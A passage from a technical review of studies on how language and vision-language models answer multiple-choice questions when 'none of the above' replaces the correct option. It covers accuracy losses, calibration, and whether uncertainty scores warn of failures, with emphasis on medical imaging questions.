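Detection was worse on questions about time, such as the order of events. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose "none of the above" in 11.7% of all Video-MME cases, but in fewer than 2% of those about temporal perception or temporal reasoning. Wang and colleagues at Duke suspected that the wrong options were more tempting on temporal questions, so they used a text encoder to measure how similar each wrong option was to the removed answer. The average similarity was 0.78 for temporal questions and 0.66 for the rest, and the pattern was the same with a second encoder.

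Difficulty alone doesn't explain the drop. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was more accurate on temporal perception than on Video-MME as a whole (72.7% against 62.8%), yet it almost never detected a missing answer there (1.8%). But the percentages are consistent with a subset of only 55 questions, so 1.8% would be a single question.

Showing Gemma3-12B more video frames raised its accuracy but made it less likely to notice that no listed option was correct. It chose "none of the above" (NOTA) in 30.9% of cases with 8 frames, 29.2% with 16 and 25.4% with 32. When the prompt instead gave it permission to say that no option was correct, it did so in 24.5%, 18.4% and 11.8% of cases. To test whether the longer input caused the decline, the researchers repeated the last of the 8 frames eight times. The rates barely changed, at 30.5% with the NOTA option and 23.3% with permission, so the new content probably caused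 most of the decline. More frames may give the model more details that match one of the wrong options. However, the decline with the NOTA option is small, and the researchers ran this check on only one model.

### Exam questions in text

Text models have the same weakness, which suggests that poor vision is not the only cause. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 28 text models on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. They let the models reason step by step before answering. When NOTA replaced the correct answer, average accuracy fell from 73.8% to 35.0%. When NOTA replaced a wrong option instead, it fell only to 67.4%.

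Accuracy fell by between 30 and 50 percentage points for 20 of the 28 models. DeepSeek-V3 lost 25 points, from 90.8% to 65.7%, and Claude 3 Haiku lost 60, from 80.2% to 20.6%. Some of the smallest drops were in weak models whose accuracy was already low.

Performance dropped least in mathematics. In their subject analysis, Tam and colleagues report a drop of 18% for college mathematics and 66% for business ethics. Their abstract gives 14.6% for mathematical reasoning and 48.1% for business ethics, so the sizes are uncertain, but the order is the same. They suggest that a model solving a mathematics problem first computes a result and then looks for it on the list, whereas in business ethics it has to compare the options, and one of them always ranks highest.

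*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) made the same change to 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. A clinician checked all the altered questions, and 68 passed. All six models were 8.8 to 38.2 percentage points less accurate on those 68 than on the original versions, even though they reasoned step by step.

The two models built for reasoning lost the least accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 correct answers to 57, and o3-mini from 65 to 54, while Llama-3.3-70B fell from 55 to 29. The other three models lost between 26 and 37 percentage points, but the paper's text and table don't match on which model had which loss. Each of the 68 questions is worth about 1.5 percentage points, so the difference between the two reasoning models' losses is uncertain. Both lost far fewer correct answers than Llama, but the models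 also differ in size and training, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

### Models that choose NOTA too readily

A high rate of "none of the above" (NOTA) answers doesn't always show that a model can tell when the correct option is missing. *MedVH* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested VLMs on medical images, mainly chest X-rays. When NOTA was the right answer, the general-purpose LLaVA-13B did best, with 47.8% accuracy. But the researchers attribute this to a tendency to choose NOTA whatever the question. When the list contained the correct answer, the model's accuracy was only 28.0%.

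CheXagent, a model trained on chest X-rays, had the highest accuracy on ordinary questions (45.8%) but noticed that the correct answer was missing in only 25.8% of cases. LLaVA-Med, a medical version of LLaVA, noticed in 2.8%. These models are old, and the scores on ordinary questions are so low that many failures may reflect a lack of medical knowledge.

*Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2025) separates a model's knowledge from its readiness to choose NOTA. Its benchmark, HumbleBench, has 22,831 questions about objects, their attributes and relations in everyday photographs. Each question has five options, the last of which is always NOTA, and NOTA is the correct answer to 14.6% of the questions. GPT-4-Turbo generated candidate questions from existing image annotations, and four members of the research team checked them against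 the images and removed 45%.

The table shows results for nine of the 27 models, in percent. The accuracy column covers questions where a listed answer is correct.

| Model | Accuracy | Chose NOTA when correct | Chose NOTA when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79.8 | 52.4 | 4.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 81.6 | 51.8 | 4.7 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 78.6 | 47.4 | 6.0 |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking-9B | 78.6 | 43.5 | 4.2 |
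| GPT-5 | 78.4 | 38.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 83.0 | 34.6 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.0 | 32.3 | 3.2 |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B | 74.7 | 10.2 | 0.6 |
| Cambrian-8B | 53.9 | 65.3 | 28.6 |

Cambrian-8B detected that the correct answer was missing more often than any of the other 26 models, but it also rejected the list in 29% of the cases where the correct answer was present. Among the models that rarely made this mistake, the best detected about half of the missing answers. Qwen3-VL-235B is newer than Qwen2.5-VL-7B and more than thirty times its size, but its detection rate was only two percentage points higher.

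The researchers also removed the correct answer from the questions that had one, so that "none of the above" (NOTA) was correct for every question. The open models then chose it an average of 26.6% of the time, close to their 25.7% on the unaltered benchmark. The low rate therefore doesn't depend on how GPT-4-Turbo wrote the questions where NOTA was already correct.

### Is NOTA really the correct answer?

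Removing the best option can make the next one acceptable. Tam and colleagues give the example of a question that asks what an unborn vertebrate is called once it has the basic structure of its kind. The correct answer is "a fetus", and the other options are a zygote, a blastocyst and an embryo. If "none of the above" replaces "a fetus", the model may well choose "an embryo", the stage just before.

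To exclude such cases, they require each question to have one exact, verifiable answer and options that don't form a sequence. For example, they reject a question about the size of a cannula (a tube inserted into a vein) with the options 18, 20, 22 and 24 gauge. The retinopathy question and others about severity would fail this rule, so in some of the clinical study's flips, the model may have chosen the nearest grade rather than failed to read the image.

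The rules are difficult to apply. GPT-4o judged which MMLU questions qualified, and it agreed with a person on 72.4% of a sample of 200. Tam and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 for this sample. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so it cannot be higher than the raw agreement. At least one of the two numbers is therefore wrong. If 72.4% is right, the test set may still contain many doubtful questions.

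If 32 of 100 altered questions have another acceptable answer, as the clinician's check of the MedQA questions suggests, a model that answered sensibly could appear to lose up to 32 points. That is as large as many of the losses that researchers have reported for unchecked questions. However, exam questions about the best treatment are probably more likely to have another acceptable answer than questions about which organ an image shows.

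Doubtful questions can't fully explain the losses, because Bedi and colleagues found losses using only questions that had passed the check. But their smallest loss was only 9 points, so for a strong reasoning model, doubtful questions could account for much of the loss on an unchecked test.

### The wording and position of the NOTA option

Models might also avoid the phrase "none of the above" itself. Tam and colleagues tested four wordings of this option on three text models. The table gives the models' percent accuracy when the option was correct.

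| Wording | LLaMA 8B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer not found | 13.4 | 22.4 | 37.6 |
| No valid options | 21.6 | 33.9 | 41.1 |
| None of the options given is correct | 25.6 | 35.8 | 49.4 |
| None of the above | 32.3 | 31.7 | 47.6 |

For LLaMA 8B, the wording changed the result by 19 points. But "none of the above" was best or close to best for all three models, and no wording brought any of them above 50%. GPT-4o mini was 89.2% accurate on the original questions, so a tendency to avoid the phrase explains at most a small part of its drop in accuracy.

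Wording can matter more in medical tests. In a separate task, Gu and colleagues paired questions with images that didn't belong to them, and the right option was "This is not a suitable question for the image". LLaVA-13B chose it in 1.4% of cases and GPT-4V in 97.8%. When the researchers changed the option to "None of the above", LLaVA improved markedly and GPT-4V got worse. GPT-4V's decline is understandable, since the two phrases differ slightly in meaning.

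The position of the "none of the above" (NOTA) option has a moderate effect. On HumbleBench, the open models' average rate was 22.7% with NOTA as the first option and 26.3% with NOTA as the last. In the Duke study, Qwen3-VL-8B ranged from 18.2% to 29.6% depending on NOTA's position. Its average over the four positions was 24.9%, almost exactly what random choice would give.

### Choosing the least incorrect option

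A better explanation is that models often compare the options without judging whether any is true. In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) kept only questions that a text model answered correctly in every order of the options, which makes lucky guesses unlikely. They then replaced the correct answer with "none of the above". LLaMA 3 70B chose it in 23% of general and 25% of medical questions, and GPT-4o chose it in about 60% of both. Because the models had consistently answered these questions correctly before, a simple lack of knowledge can't explain the failures.

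The researchers also turned each option into a separate true-or-false question. On the general questions, LLaMA 3 70B accepted 97.2% of the correct options but rejected only 41.7% of the wrong ones. GPT-4o accepted 95.1% and rejected 73.0%. A model can therefore rank the correct option first and still accept several others as true. Such a model does well on an ordinary test, but when the correct option is removed, it chooses the next-ranked one.

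Rejecting every option in a list is also harder than rejecting one. If GPT-4o judged three wrong options independently, with a 73% chance of rejecting each, it would reject all three only 39% of the time ($0.73^3$). It chose NOTA more often than that, perhaps because the options it wrongly accepts are concentrated in a few questions.

If this explanation is right, models should do better when the remaining options are clearly wrong. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas, 2026) tested this with images of birds and dogs. Each option described the appearance of a species or breed without naming it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified 64.9% of the birds correctly, but when NOTA replaced the correct description, it chose NOTA only 3.2% of the time. InternVL2.5-8B chose it 17.7% of the time. In an easy version of the dog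 questions, where the wrong options came from unrelated domains, both models chose NOTA almost every time.

Miyai and colleagues' older results are more mixed. With a "none of the above" option, five of their seven models had higher paired scores when the options were unrelated to the question than when only the correct one was missing. GPT-4V scored 65.6% with unrelated options and 50.5% with only the correct one missing, but CogVLM scored 18.3% and 39.3%, respectively.

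Clinical questions are more like the difficult bird questions than the easy dog ones, because their options all come from one dataset, so removing the correct answer leaves a list of similar diagnoses.

### Is there also a habit of answering?

Another possibility is that models have learned to choose a listed option whatever the image shows. Tong and colleagues tested this by replacing every photograph with random noise. NOTA is then the only defensible answer, but the 20 open models chose it an average of 54.1% of the time.

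Comparing these results with those on real photographs from which the correct option had been removed separates two kinds of model:

| Model | Chose NOTA, noise image | Chose NOTA, real image without correct option |
|---|---|---|
| VILA1.5-8B | 12.7 | 12.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B | 19.0 | 8.9 |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking-9B | 77.5 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.5 | 28.9 |

VILA1.5-8B almost always picks a listed option, whether the image is a real photograph or noise, which is consistent with a habit of choosing from the list. Qwen2.5-VL-7B does not have this habit, since it rejects nine out of ten lists when the image is noise. When it picks a wrong option for a real photograph, it is probably responding to some detail that supports that option.

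Models may choose a listed option even when an image shows very little detail. Atabuzzaman and colleagues heavily blurred their images, kept the correct option and added "none of the above" (NOTA). Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose NOTA in only 5% to 10% of cases, although its accuracy on the blurred bird images had fallen to about 36% without that option. InternVL2.5-8B chose NOTA in 85% to 97% of cases. A poor scan resembles a blurred photograph more than noise, so a model that rejects pure noise may still pick a diagnosis from a scan too unclear to support one.

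### How people compare

People find these questions difficult too. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "none of the above" was the correct answer. That loss of about 20 points is half the average loss of the 28 text models, but the students took a different test.

In a more direct comparison, Tong and colleagues had five people with university degrees each answer 100 questions. Half were ordinary HumbleBench questions. In the other half, the researchers had replaced the correct option with another plausible wrong one, so NOTA was the only right answer.

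On the ordinary questions, people chose NOTA in 67.5% of the cases where it was correct, compared with 52.5% for Gemini-3-Flash, the best model. When the correct answer was listed, Gemini-3-Flash chose it 76.7% of the time, compared with 68.1% for people. People wrongly chose NOTA more often (7.6% against 3.3%), so part of their advantage comes from choosing it more readily. The 67.5% figure for people is based on only 40 answers, eight from each person.

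People chose NOTA in 62.0% of their 250 answers to the altered questions. The open models averaged 24.3% on the same questions, though GLM-4.1V-Thinking-9B reached 60.8%. The comparison slightly favours the models, because their version had one fewer wrong option to reject.

Even the human annotators missed 38% of the altered questions, some of which may have been unclear. On the 25 ordinary questions that all five annotators answered, most of them chose the official answer to 21 and a different answer to one, and they reached no majority on the other three. A score near 100% is therefore unrealistic for this benchmark. The annotators were judging everyday photographs, so their results are weak evidence of how often a clinician would notice that the right diagnosis is missing from a list.

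## Does uncertainty rise when the correct option is removed?

Fazla and colleagues hypothesized that average uncertainty would rise as accuracy fell in both tests (H1). The table gives each model's accuracy in percent and the change in its average uncertainty, measured by Label NLL on a scale from 0 to 100. Accuracies on the changed questions are the original values minus the reported losses.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, added option | Accuracy, withheld answer | Uncertainty change, added option | Uncertainty change, withheld answer |
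|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 37.2 | 35.6 | 6.4 | +3.2 | +2.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 42.4 | 40.0 | 14.9 | +4.2 | +5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.2 | 40.7 | 9.5 | −0.6 | −1.9 |
| Molmo-7B | 33.9 | 33.5 | 1.6 | −24.1 | −28.3 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 35.5 | 32.1 | 16.2 | +4.5 | −0.8 |
| LLaVA-OV-8B | 42.8 | 37.9 | 17.8 | +1.6 | +2.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 39.3 | 37.3 | 11.7 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 44.1 | 41.3 | 17.6 | +3.5 | +1.9 |
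| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 39.0 | 36.5 | 13.0 | +6.0 | −0.8 |
| Molmo-72B | 35.2 | 34.4 | 8.2 | +4.9 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.0 | 40.2 | 31.4 | +4.9 | +2.4 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 43.0 | 36.5 | 30.7 | +3.1 | +0.6 |

Adding a "none of the above" (NOTA) option lowered the models' accuracy by 0.4 to 6.8 points. Withholding the correct answer lowered it by 12.3 to 32.7 points, leaving ten of the twelve models below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Qwen2.5-VL-72B and GPT-4.1-Mini lost the most accuracy when NOTA was added and the least when the correct answer was withheld. They probably choose NOTA more readily than the other models, which hurts accuracy when the correct answer is listed but helps when it is missing.

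When the correct option was removed, label NLL rose by an average of only 1.1 points on the eleven models other than Molmo-7B, while their accuracy fell by an average of 24.6 points. On Molmo-7B, label NLL fell by 28 points, so the model became far more confident as its accuracy dropped almost to zero.

The other seven scores did little better. Across all pairs of model and score, average uncertainty rose in 56, fell in 39 and stayed the same in one. It changed by 3 points or less in 55 of the 96. The largest rise was 11.8 points, less than the smallest loss of accuracy.

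H1 holds in a little over half of the pairs if any rise in uncertainty counts, but in none if uncertainty has to rise by at least as much as accuracy falls. In the added-option test, by contrast, uncertainty rose by at least that much in 52 pairs, and Fazla and colleagues consider H1 largely satisfied there.

### Why calibration gets worse

When accuracy falls and confidence doesn't, calibration has to suffer, and a short calculation shows by how much. If the model is overconfident in every group of answers, ECE is simply average confidence minus accuracy. Confidence is one minus uncertainty, so

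$$\Delta\text{ECE} = \text{accuracy loss} - \text{rise in average uncertainty}$$

For GPT-4.1-Mini with Label NLL, accuracy fell by 12.3 points, from 43% to 31%, while average confidence fell by only 0.6 points, from about 83% to 82%. The difference between these drops is 11.7 points, close to the reported 12.0-point rise in ECE.

| Model (Label NLL) | Accuracy loss | Rise in uncertainty | Expected rise in ECE | Reported rise in ECE |
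|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 12.3 | 0.6 | 11.7 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 15.6 | 2.4 | 13.2 | 12.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 27.5 | 5.5 | 22.0 | 19.0 |
| MedGemma-4B | 30.8 | 2.1 | 28.7 | 27.2 |
| Molmo-7B | 32.3 | −28.3 | 60.6 | 38.7 |

The formula comes within 3 points of the reported value for every model except Molmo-7B, probably because that model was underconfident on some groups of original questions and overconfident on others, which the formula doesn't allow for. With the answers withheld, its ECE of 72.0% and accuracy of 1.6% imply an average confidence of about 74%. Subtracting the 28-point change gives about 45% for the original questions, only 11 points above the model's accuracy. If the model had been overconfident throughout, its original ECE would also have been about 11%, but it was 33.3%.

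ECE worsened in all 96 pairs, by 2.5 to 38.7 points. In the added-option test, the changes were small and often not statistically significant.

The Brier score mostly got worse too, but for PRO it improved on four models (Qwen2-VL-7B, MedGemma-27B and both Molmo models). This doesn't necessarily mean that PRO's confidence estimates became more reliable, because a method that gives low confidence to most answers gets a better Brier score when more of them are wrong. For example, an answer with a confidence of 0.3 contributes 0.49 if it is right and only 0.09 if it is wrong. PRO's ECE still rose on all four models.

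### When the ranking reverses

A threshold could still be useful if wrong answers kept higher uncertainty than right ones, but this ranking often reversed. Fazla and colleagues report the change in AUROC for each test. Adding these changes to the original values gives an AUROC below 50% in 78 of the 96 pairs when the correct answer was withheld. For Label NLL, it was below 50% on eight of the twelve models.

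The table gives the AUROC on the original questions and then with the answer withheld, in percent.

| Model | Label NLL | Sample consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72.0 → 60.1 | 65.7 → 67.7 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 64.2 → 54.7 | 57.1 → 52.7 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 67.0 → 50.5 | 62.8 → 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 67.0 → 48.2 | 61.5 → 49.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 65.6 → 43.6 | 63.9 → 45.2 |
| MedGemma-4B | 57.8 → 40.6 | 50.8 → 47.4 |
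| Molmo-7B | 49.1 → 17.7 | 54.9 → 22.0 |

NOTA is the only right answer in this test, so an AUROC below 50% means that the model was usually less certain when it correctly chose NOTA than when it chose a wrong option. Suppose a model answers five such questions. It chooses NOTA twice, with uncertainties of 0.5 and 0.6, and a wrong grade three times, with uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Reviewing only the answers with uncertainty above 0.4 would mean checking both correct answers and missing all three errors.

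Sending a correct NOTA answer to a doctor does little harm, because a doctor should review such a case anyway. The harm comes from wrong grades that pass without review. A hospital can't fix this by reversing the threshold, because the ranking is in the right order on ordinary questions and nobody knows in advance which questions lack a correct option.

Some of these reversals may be due to chance. Values of 48% or 49% are hard to distinguish from 50%, and the models were rarely right, so each AUROC depends on a small number of correct answers (only a few dozen for Molmo-7B). But Molmo-7B's 17.7% is too far below 50% to be chance, and the results for MedGemma-4B, Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-OV-8B (43.3%) also look like real reversals.

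A rise in uncertainty doesn't guarantee a useful warning. Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and GPT-4.1-Mini were the three models on which all eight scores rose when the correct answer was withheld. EigenEmbed's 11.8-point rise on Qwen2-VL-7B was the largest in the test, but its AUROC on that model fell from 63.2% to 37.3%, so much of the added uncertainty must have gone to correct answers. This may be because a NOTA response is worded very differently from a diagnosis, so a model that switches between the two produces widely scattered embeddings.

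Qwen2.5-VL-32B had the same problem. Its Maximum NLL rose by 10.6 points, while the AUROC of that score fell from 58.8% to 21.0%.

### The extra option has more effect than the missing answer

The clearest exception is sample consistency on Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Uncertainty by this measure rose by 11.3 points when the correct answer was withheld, while accuracy fell by 15.6 points, so ECE worsened by only 2.5 points. AUROC improved slightly, to 67.7%. Semantic entropy, which uses the same repeated answers, gave almost the same results.

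The added-option test suggests that this result is not a response to the missing answer. When NOTA was added and the correct answer stayed on the list, sample consistency on the same model rose by 18.3 points. On GPT-4.1-Mini, it rose by 22.1 points when NOTA was added and by 0.4 when NOTA replaced the correct answer.

For all twelve models, sample consistency was higher in the added-option test than in the withheld-answer test, with an average rise of 9.1 points in the first and 1.5 in the second. A hospital that used this measure as an alarm would get more warnings when the correct diagnosis was listed than when it was missing.

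The likely cause is the number of options. The added-option test makes the list one option longer, which gives repeated answers more ways to differ, as Fazla and colleagues also suggest. The withheld-answer test keeps the list at its original length. *SinhalaMMLU* (2025), a benchmark of Sri Lankan exam questions for text models, is consistent with this explanation. Models tended to be more confident when one wrong option was removed at random from its five-option questions.

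A fairer comparison would replace a wrong option with NOTA, which keeps the correct answer and the number of options the same. If uncertainty were higher when NOTA replaced the correct answer than when it replaced a wrong one, the missing answer would explain the difference. Tam and colleagues built both versions for text models but analyzed confidence only when NOTA was correct. Fazla and colleagues did not test the version where NOTA replaces a wrong option.

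The extra option did help in one way, by raising the AUROC of sample consistency on eleven of the twelve models. It rose from 57.1% to 69.0% on GPT-4.1-Mini and from 65.7% to 73.6% on Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The 73.6% is higher than the best result on the original questions, 72.0% for Label NLL. An uncertain model may choose NOTA in some of its repeated answers, which reveals uncertainty that would otherwise go undetected. However, these two models also lost more than 6 points of accuracy, and some of the errors that the score now detects may be new ones, in which the model alternated between the correct answer and NOTA.

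### How removing an option can leave confidence high

Uncertainty may fail to rise because letter probabilities only compare the listed options with each other. Suppose a model gives the four grades in the retinopathy question probabilities of 0.70, 0.27, 0.02 and 0.01, and the first is correct. If we remove the first option and rescale the others to sum to 1, the second gets 0.27 / 0.30 = 0.90. The model is now wrong but more confident than before, and label NLL falls from 0.36 to 0.11.

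The outcome depends on how the remaining probability was spread. In an earlier example with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, rescaling gave the wrong answer 0.67, so uncertainty rose slightly. In general, if the best option has probability $p_1$ and the second has $p_2$, removing the best one makes the model more confident whenever

$$\frac{p_2}{1-p_1} > p_1$$

For $p_1 = 0.70$, this happens when $p_2$ is above 0.21. Uncertainty therefore falls when there is one strong rival and rises when there are several weak ones. These effects can cancel across many questions, leaving the average unchanged.

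This is only an illustration, and the NOTA option complicates it because it takes some of the probability. In the first example, NOTA would need a probability of 0.22 to bring the wrong option back down to 0.70. If NOTA gets much less, the wrong option's confidence stays at least as high as the correct option's was.

Real models also don't rescale exactly. Exact rescaling requires the ratio between any two options' probabilities to stay the same whatever other options are listed, which choice theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested this on Jev, a commercial text model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. They added one option at a time to questions such as which banking request a customer's message expresses. Adding an option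 from an unrelated field typically changed the odds between the correct answer and its strongest rival by a factor of about 1.2, even though the new option received at most 0.1% of the probability. Adding a paraphrase of the rival changed them by a factor of up to 1.7.

Removing an unlikely option can also lower the probability of the most likely one. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a study of how language models answer survey questions, gives the example of a question about how important family is. When the researchers removed "not at all important", which had very little probability, the probability of "very important" could drop from 84% to 75%. If the remaining probabilities had only been rescaled, it would have risen slightly.

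Rescaling is still a fair first approximation. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) studied Jev and two similar models, Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, on lists with several correct options. Munot removed the correct option with the highest probability, then compared the next correct option's probability with rescaling's prediction. The average difference ranged from 0.01 to 0.13. For Jev, on questions about which passages support an answer, the prediction was 0.80 and the actual value was 0.67. The remaining option was also correct, so its high probability was not a mistake, but the same redistribution would favour a wrong option if no correct one were left.

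Fazla and colleagues don't report the change in uncertainty separately for questions the model first got right and those it first got wrong. The models got 53% to 66% of the original questions wrong, and on those, the option they chose is still available after the correct one is removed. Suppose a model gives a wrong grade 0.60, the correct one 0.30 and the rest 0.10. When the correct grade is removed, rescaling raises the wrong one to 0.86, and the model repeats its mistake with more confidence. A flat average could therefore hide a rise in uncertainty on questions the model first got right and a fall on those it first got wrong. Either way, users see both kinds of error with the usual level of confidence.

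### Confidence in video and text models

Other studies have directly measured confidence with the correct answer removed. In a study of video questions, Wang and colleagues at Duke recorded the probability that each of six models gave its chosen option, which is the probability used to compute Label NLL. They plotted the distribution of these probabilities for the original questions and for the same questions with NOTA replacing the correct answer. The two distributions largely overlapped for all six models. Gemma3-4B and Gemma3-12B had confidence close to 1 on nearly all answers in both cases.

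They also compared the probabilities of the chosen wrong option and NOTA. The wrong option's probability was usually high, and NOTA's was near zero. This matters for the rescaling example because when NOTA has almost no probability, the remaining options share nearly all of it. The study presents these results as graphs without averages, so they can't be compared precisely with the clinical figures.

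In text models, Tam and colleagues measured the probability that GPT-4o mini gave to its chosen letter on exam questions. When "none of the above" replaced the correct answer, this confidence fell by an average of only 0.03, while accuracy fell from 89.2% to 48.7%. By subject, the change in confidence ranged from a fall of 0.06 in international law to a rise of 0.01 in college mathematics. The model reasoned step by step in the accuracy test but answered immediately in the confidence test. That difference alone is unlikely to explain why confidence fell by 3 points and accuracy by 40.

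College mathematics also differs from the clinical results in that confidence rose by 0.048 on the questions the model answered correctly and didn't change on those it got wrong. The model was therefore not hesitant when it correctly chose NOTA, whereas many of the clinical models seem to be. This fits Tam and colleagues' suggestion that models calculate a result in mathematics before looking for it in the list, although the model had no room to write out a calculation in this test.

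Models that are well calibrated on ordinary questions can still be overconfident when the correct option is missing. In one of Munot's datasets, a model reads the facts of a case from the European Court of Human Rights and chooses the articles of the Convention that the state violated. When exactly one of the ten listed articles was correct, the three models were very well calibrated, with an ECE of 1% to 3%. In another 153 cases, the state had violated none of the articles and the list had no NOTA option. The average probability of the top choice in these cases was between 0.83 and 0.87, compared with 0.10 if a model had spread its probability evenly across the articles.

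GPT-6 Luna Decisions sometimes refused to answer instead of returning probabilities. It refused about 46% of the lists that Munot had filled with options drawn at random from other questions, so its averages omit many of the cases where it may have detected a problem. When Munot added either a fitting option or NOTA to one refused list, the model answered. Refusals may therefore provide some of the warning that the probabilities lack, but a single list is weak evidence, and Jev and d1 never refused.

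## Can uncertainty on the original question show which answers will fail?

Uncertainty barely rises when the correct option is removed, so it gives little warning of failure at that point, but uncertainty on the original question might still give one. Fazla and colleagues' second hypothesis (H2) is that answers with high baseline uncertainty are the ones that change when the options change, whatever their uncertainty is afterwards.

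The test uses only the questions that a model first answered correctly. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, that is 47.0% of 1,680, or about 790 questions. In the withheld-answer test, an answer counts as stable if the model switches to "none of the above" (NOTA). If H2 is right, the answers that flip should have had higher baseline uncertainty than the stable ones.

### Differences between averages

When NOTA was added, answers that flipped had higher average baseline uncertainty than answers that stayed the same in all 96 pairs of model and score. When the correct answer was withheld, this was true in 85 of the 96 pairs.

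Fazla and colleagues express each group's average uncertainty relative to the average for all initially correct answers. On this scale, for sample consistency on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, flips were 164% above the overall average in the added-option test but only 21% above it in the withheld-answer test. Part of this drop is automatic, because when most answers flip, the flips largely determine the overall average and can't be far above it. Compared directly with stable answers, flips were 3.8 times as uncertain in the added-option test and 3.2 times in the withheld-answer test.

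Similarly, wrong answers that became right after the change had usually been more uncertain than those that stayed wrong. High baseline uncertainty therefore goes with both right answers becoming wrong and wrong answers becoming right. In the withheld-answer test, few wrong answers became right (only five for Molmo-7B), and the researchers treat that result as exploratory.

A score that helps detect errors doesn't always predict flips. On GPT-4.1-Mini, EigenEmbed separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 57%. But its baseline values for flips were only 5% above average when NOTA was added, and 2% below average when the answer was withheld.

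### Predicting individual flips

Two groups can have clearly different average scores and still overlap so much that the score is of little use for judging any single answer. Fazla and colleagues therefore also use AUROC to measure how well baseline uncertainty ranks flips above stable answers. The table shows the Label NLL results, in percent, for ten of the twelve models.

| Model | Flips, added option | AUROC, added option | Flips, withheld answer | AUROC, withheld answer |
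|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-72B | 12 | 87.2 | 83 | 77.0 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 18 | 85.8 | 81 | 69.2 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 24 | 85.6 | 77 | 57.6 |
| MedGemma-4B | 16 | 81.4 | 88 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18 | 81.2 | 84 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 25 | 79.8 | 60 | 64.8 |
| LLaVA-OV-8B | 31 | 79.5 | 78 | 69.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 24 | 77.8 | 78 | 72.2 |
| Molmo-7B | 15 | 68.5 | 97 | 65.6 |
| MedGemma-27B | 20 | 67.2 | 80 | 67.0 |

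Across all twelve models, the AUROC of Label NLL ranged from 67.2% to 87.2% with NOTA added and from 57.6% to 77.0% with the answer withheld.

When an option was added, Label NLL predicted flips better on every model than it had predicted errors on the unchanged questions. For Molmo-72B, no score had an AUROC above 59.8% for errors, but Label NLL reached 87.2% for flips. This is probably because a flip depends mostly on how close the model was to choosing another answer, which the letter's probability measures fairly directly, whereas an error depends on the patient. Confidently wrong answers also make errors harder to predict, but they don't affect the flip test because it includes only answers that were originally correct.

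In the withheld-answer test, the signal was weaker on all ten models in the table. It was weakest on LLaVA-v1.6-7B, with an AUROC of 57.6% and a margin of error of about 5 points. Its AUPRC was 63.0% with NOTA added, far above the no-skill value of 23.7%, but 77.3% with the answer withheld, barely above the no-skill value of 76.8%. Molmo-7B's AUPRC with the answer withheld was 98.4%, also only slightly above its no-skill value of 97.3%. Only about 15 of Molmo-7B's correct answers remained correct in that test, so its AUROC of 65.6% could easily be off by 12 points.

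Twelve of the 96 score-model pairs were close to or below the no-skill level in the withheld-answer test, and five of the twelve were on MedGemma-27B. Maximum NLL had an AUROC of 34.9% on that model, so the answers it marked as safer were more likely to flip. Label NLL reached 67.0% for the same answers. The two scores differ only in that Maximum NLL also considers the tokens other than the letter, so those tokens, which mostly carry wording, must have caused the reversal.

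Label NLL was the best predictor of flips on most models, even though sample consistency and semantic entropy separated the group averages most clearly. A few very uncertain answers can raise a group's average a lot, but they hardly affect AUROC, which compares answers in pairs. Sample consistency also gives a score of 0 to every answer that the model repeats each time, and AUROC counts those ties as half. Sample consistency still beat Label NLL in the added-option test on Molmo-7B (79.5% against 68.5%) and MedGemma-27B (73.2% against 67.2%).

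### What a threshold would catch

An AUROC doesn't directly tell a user how many flips a threshold would catch. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, we can estimate this by assuming that the baseline uncertainties of flips and of stable answers follow two normal distributions of equal width. If their means are $d$ standard deviations apart, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The AUROC of 79.8% in the added-option test gives a distance of 1.18, and the 64.8% in the withheld-answer test gives 0.54. Suppose a threshold lies $z$ standard deviations above the mean of the stable answers. It then catches a share $\Phi(d-z)$ of the flips. The table applies this to 100 initially correct answers. All of its figures except the flip rates are arithmetic, not measurements.

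| | Added option | Withheld answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that flip | 25 | 60 |
| Share of stable answers flagged | 20% | 30% |
| Stable answers flagged | 15.0 | 12.0 |
| Flips flagged | 15.8 | 30.3 |
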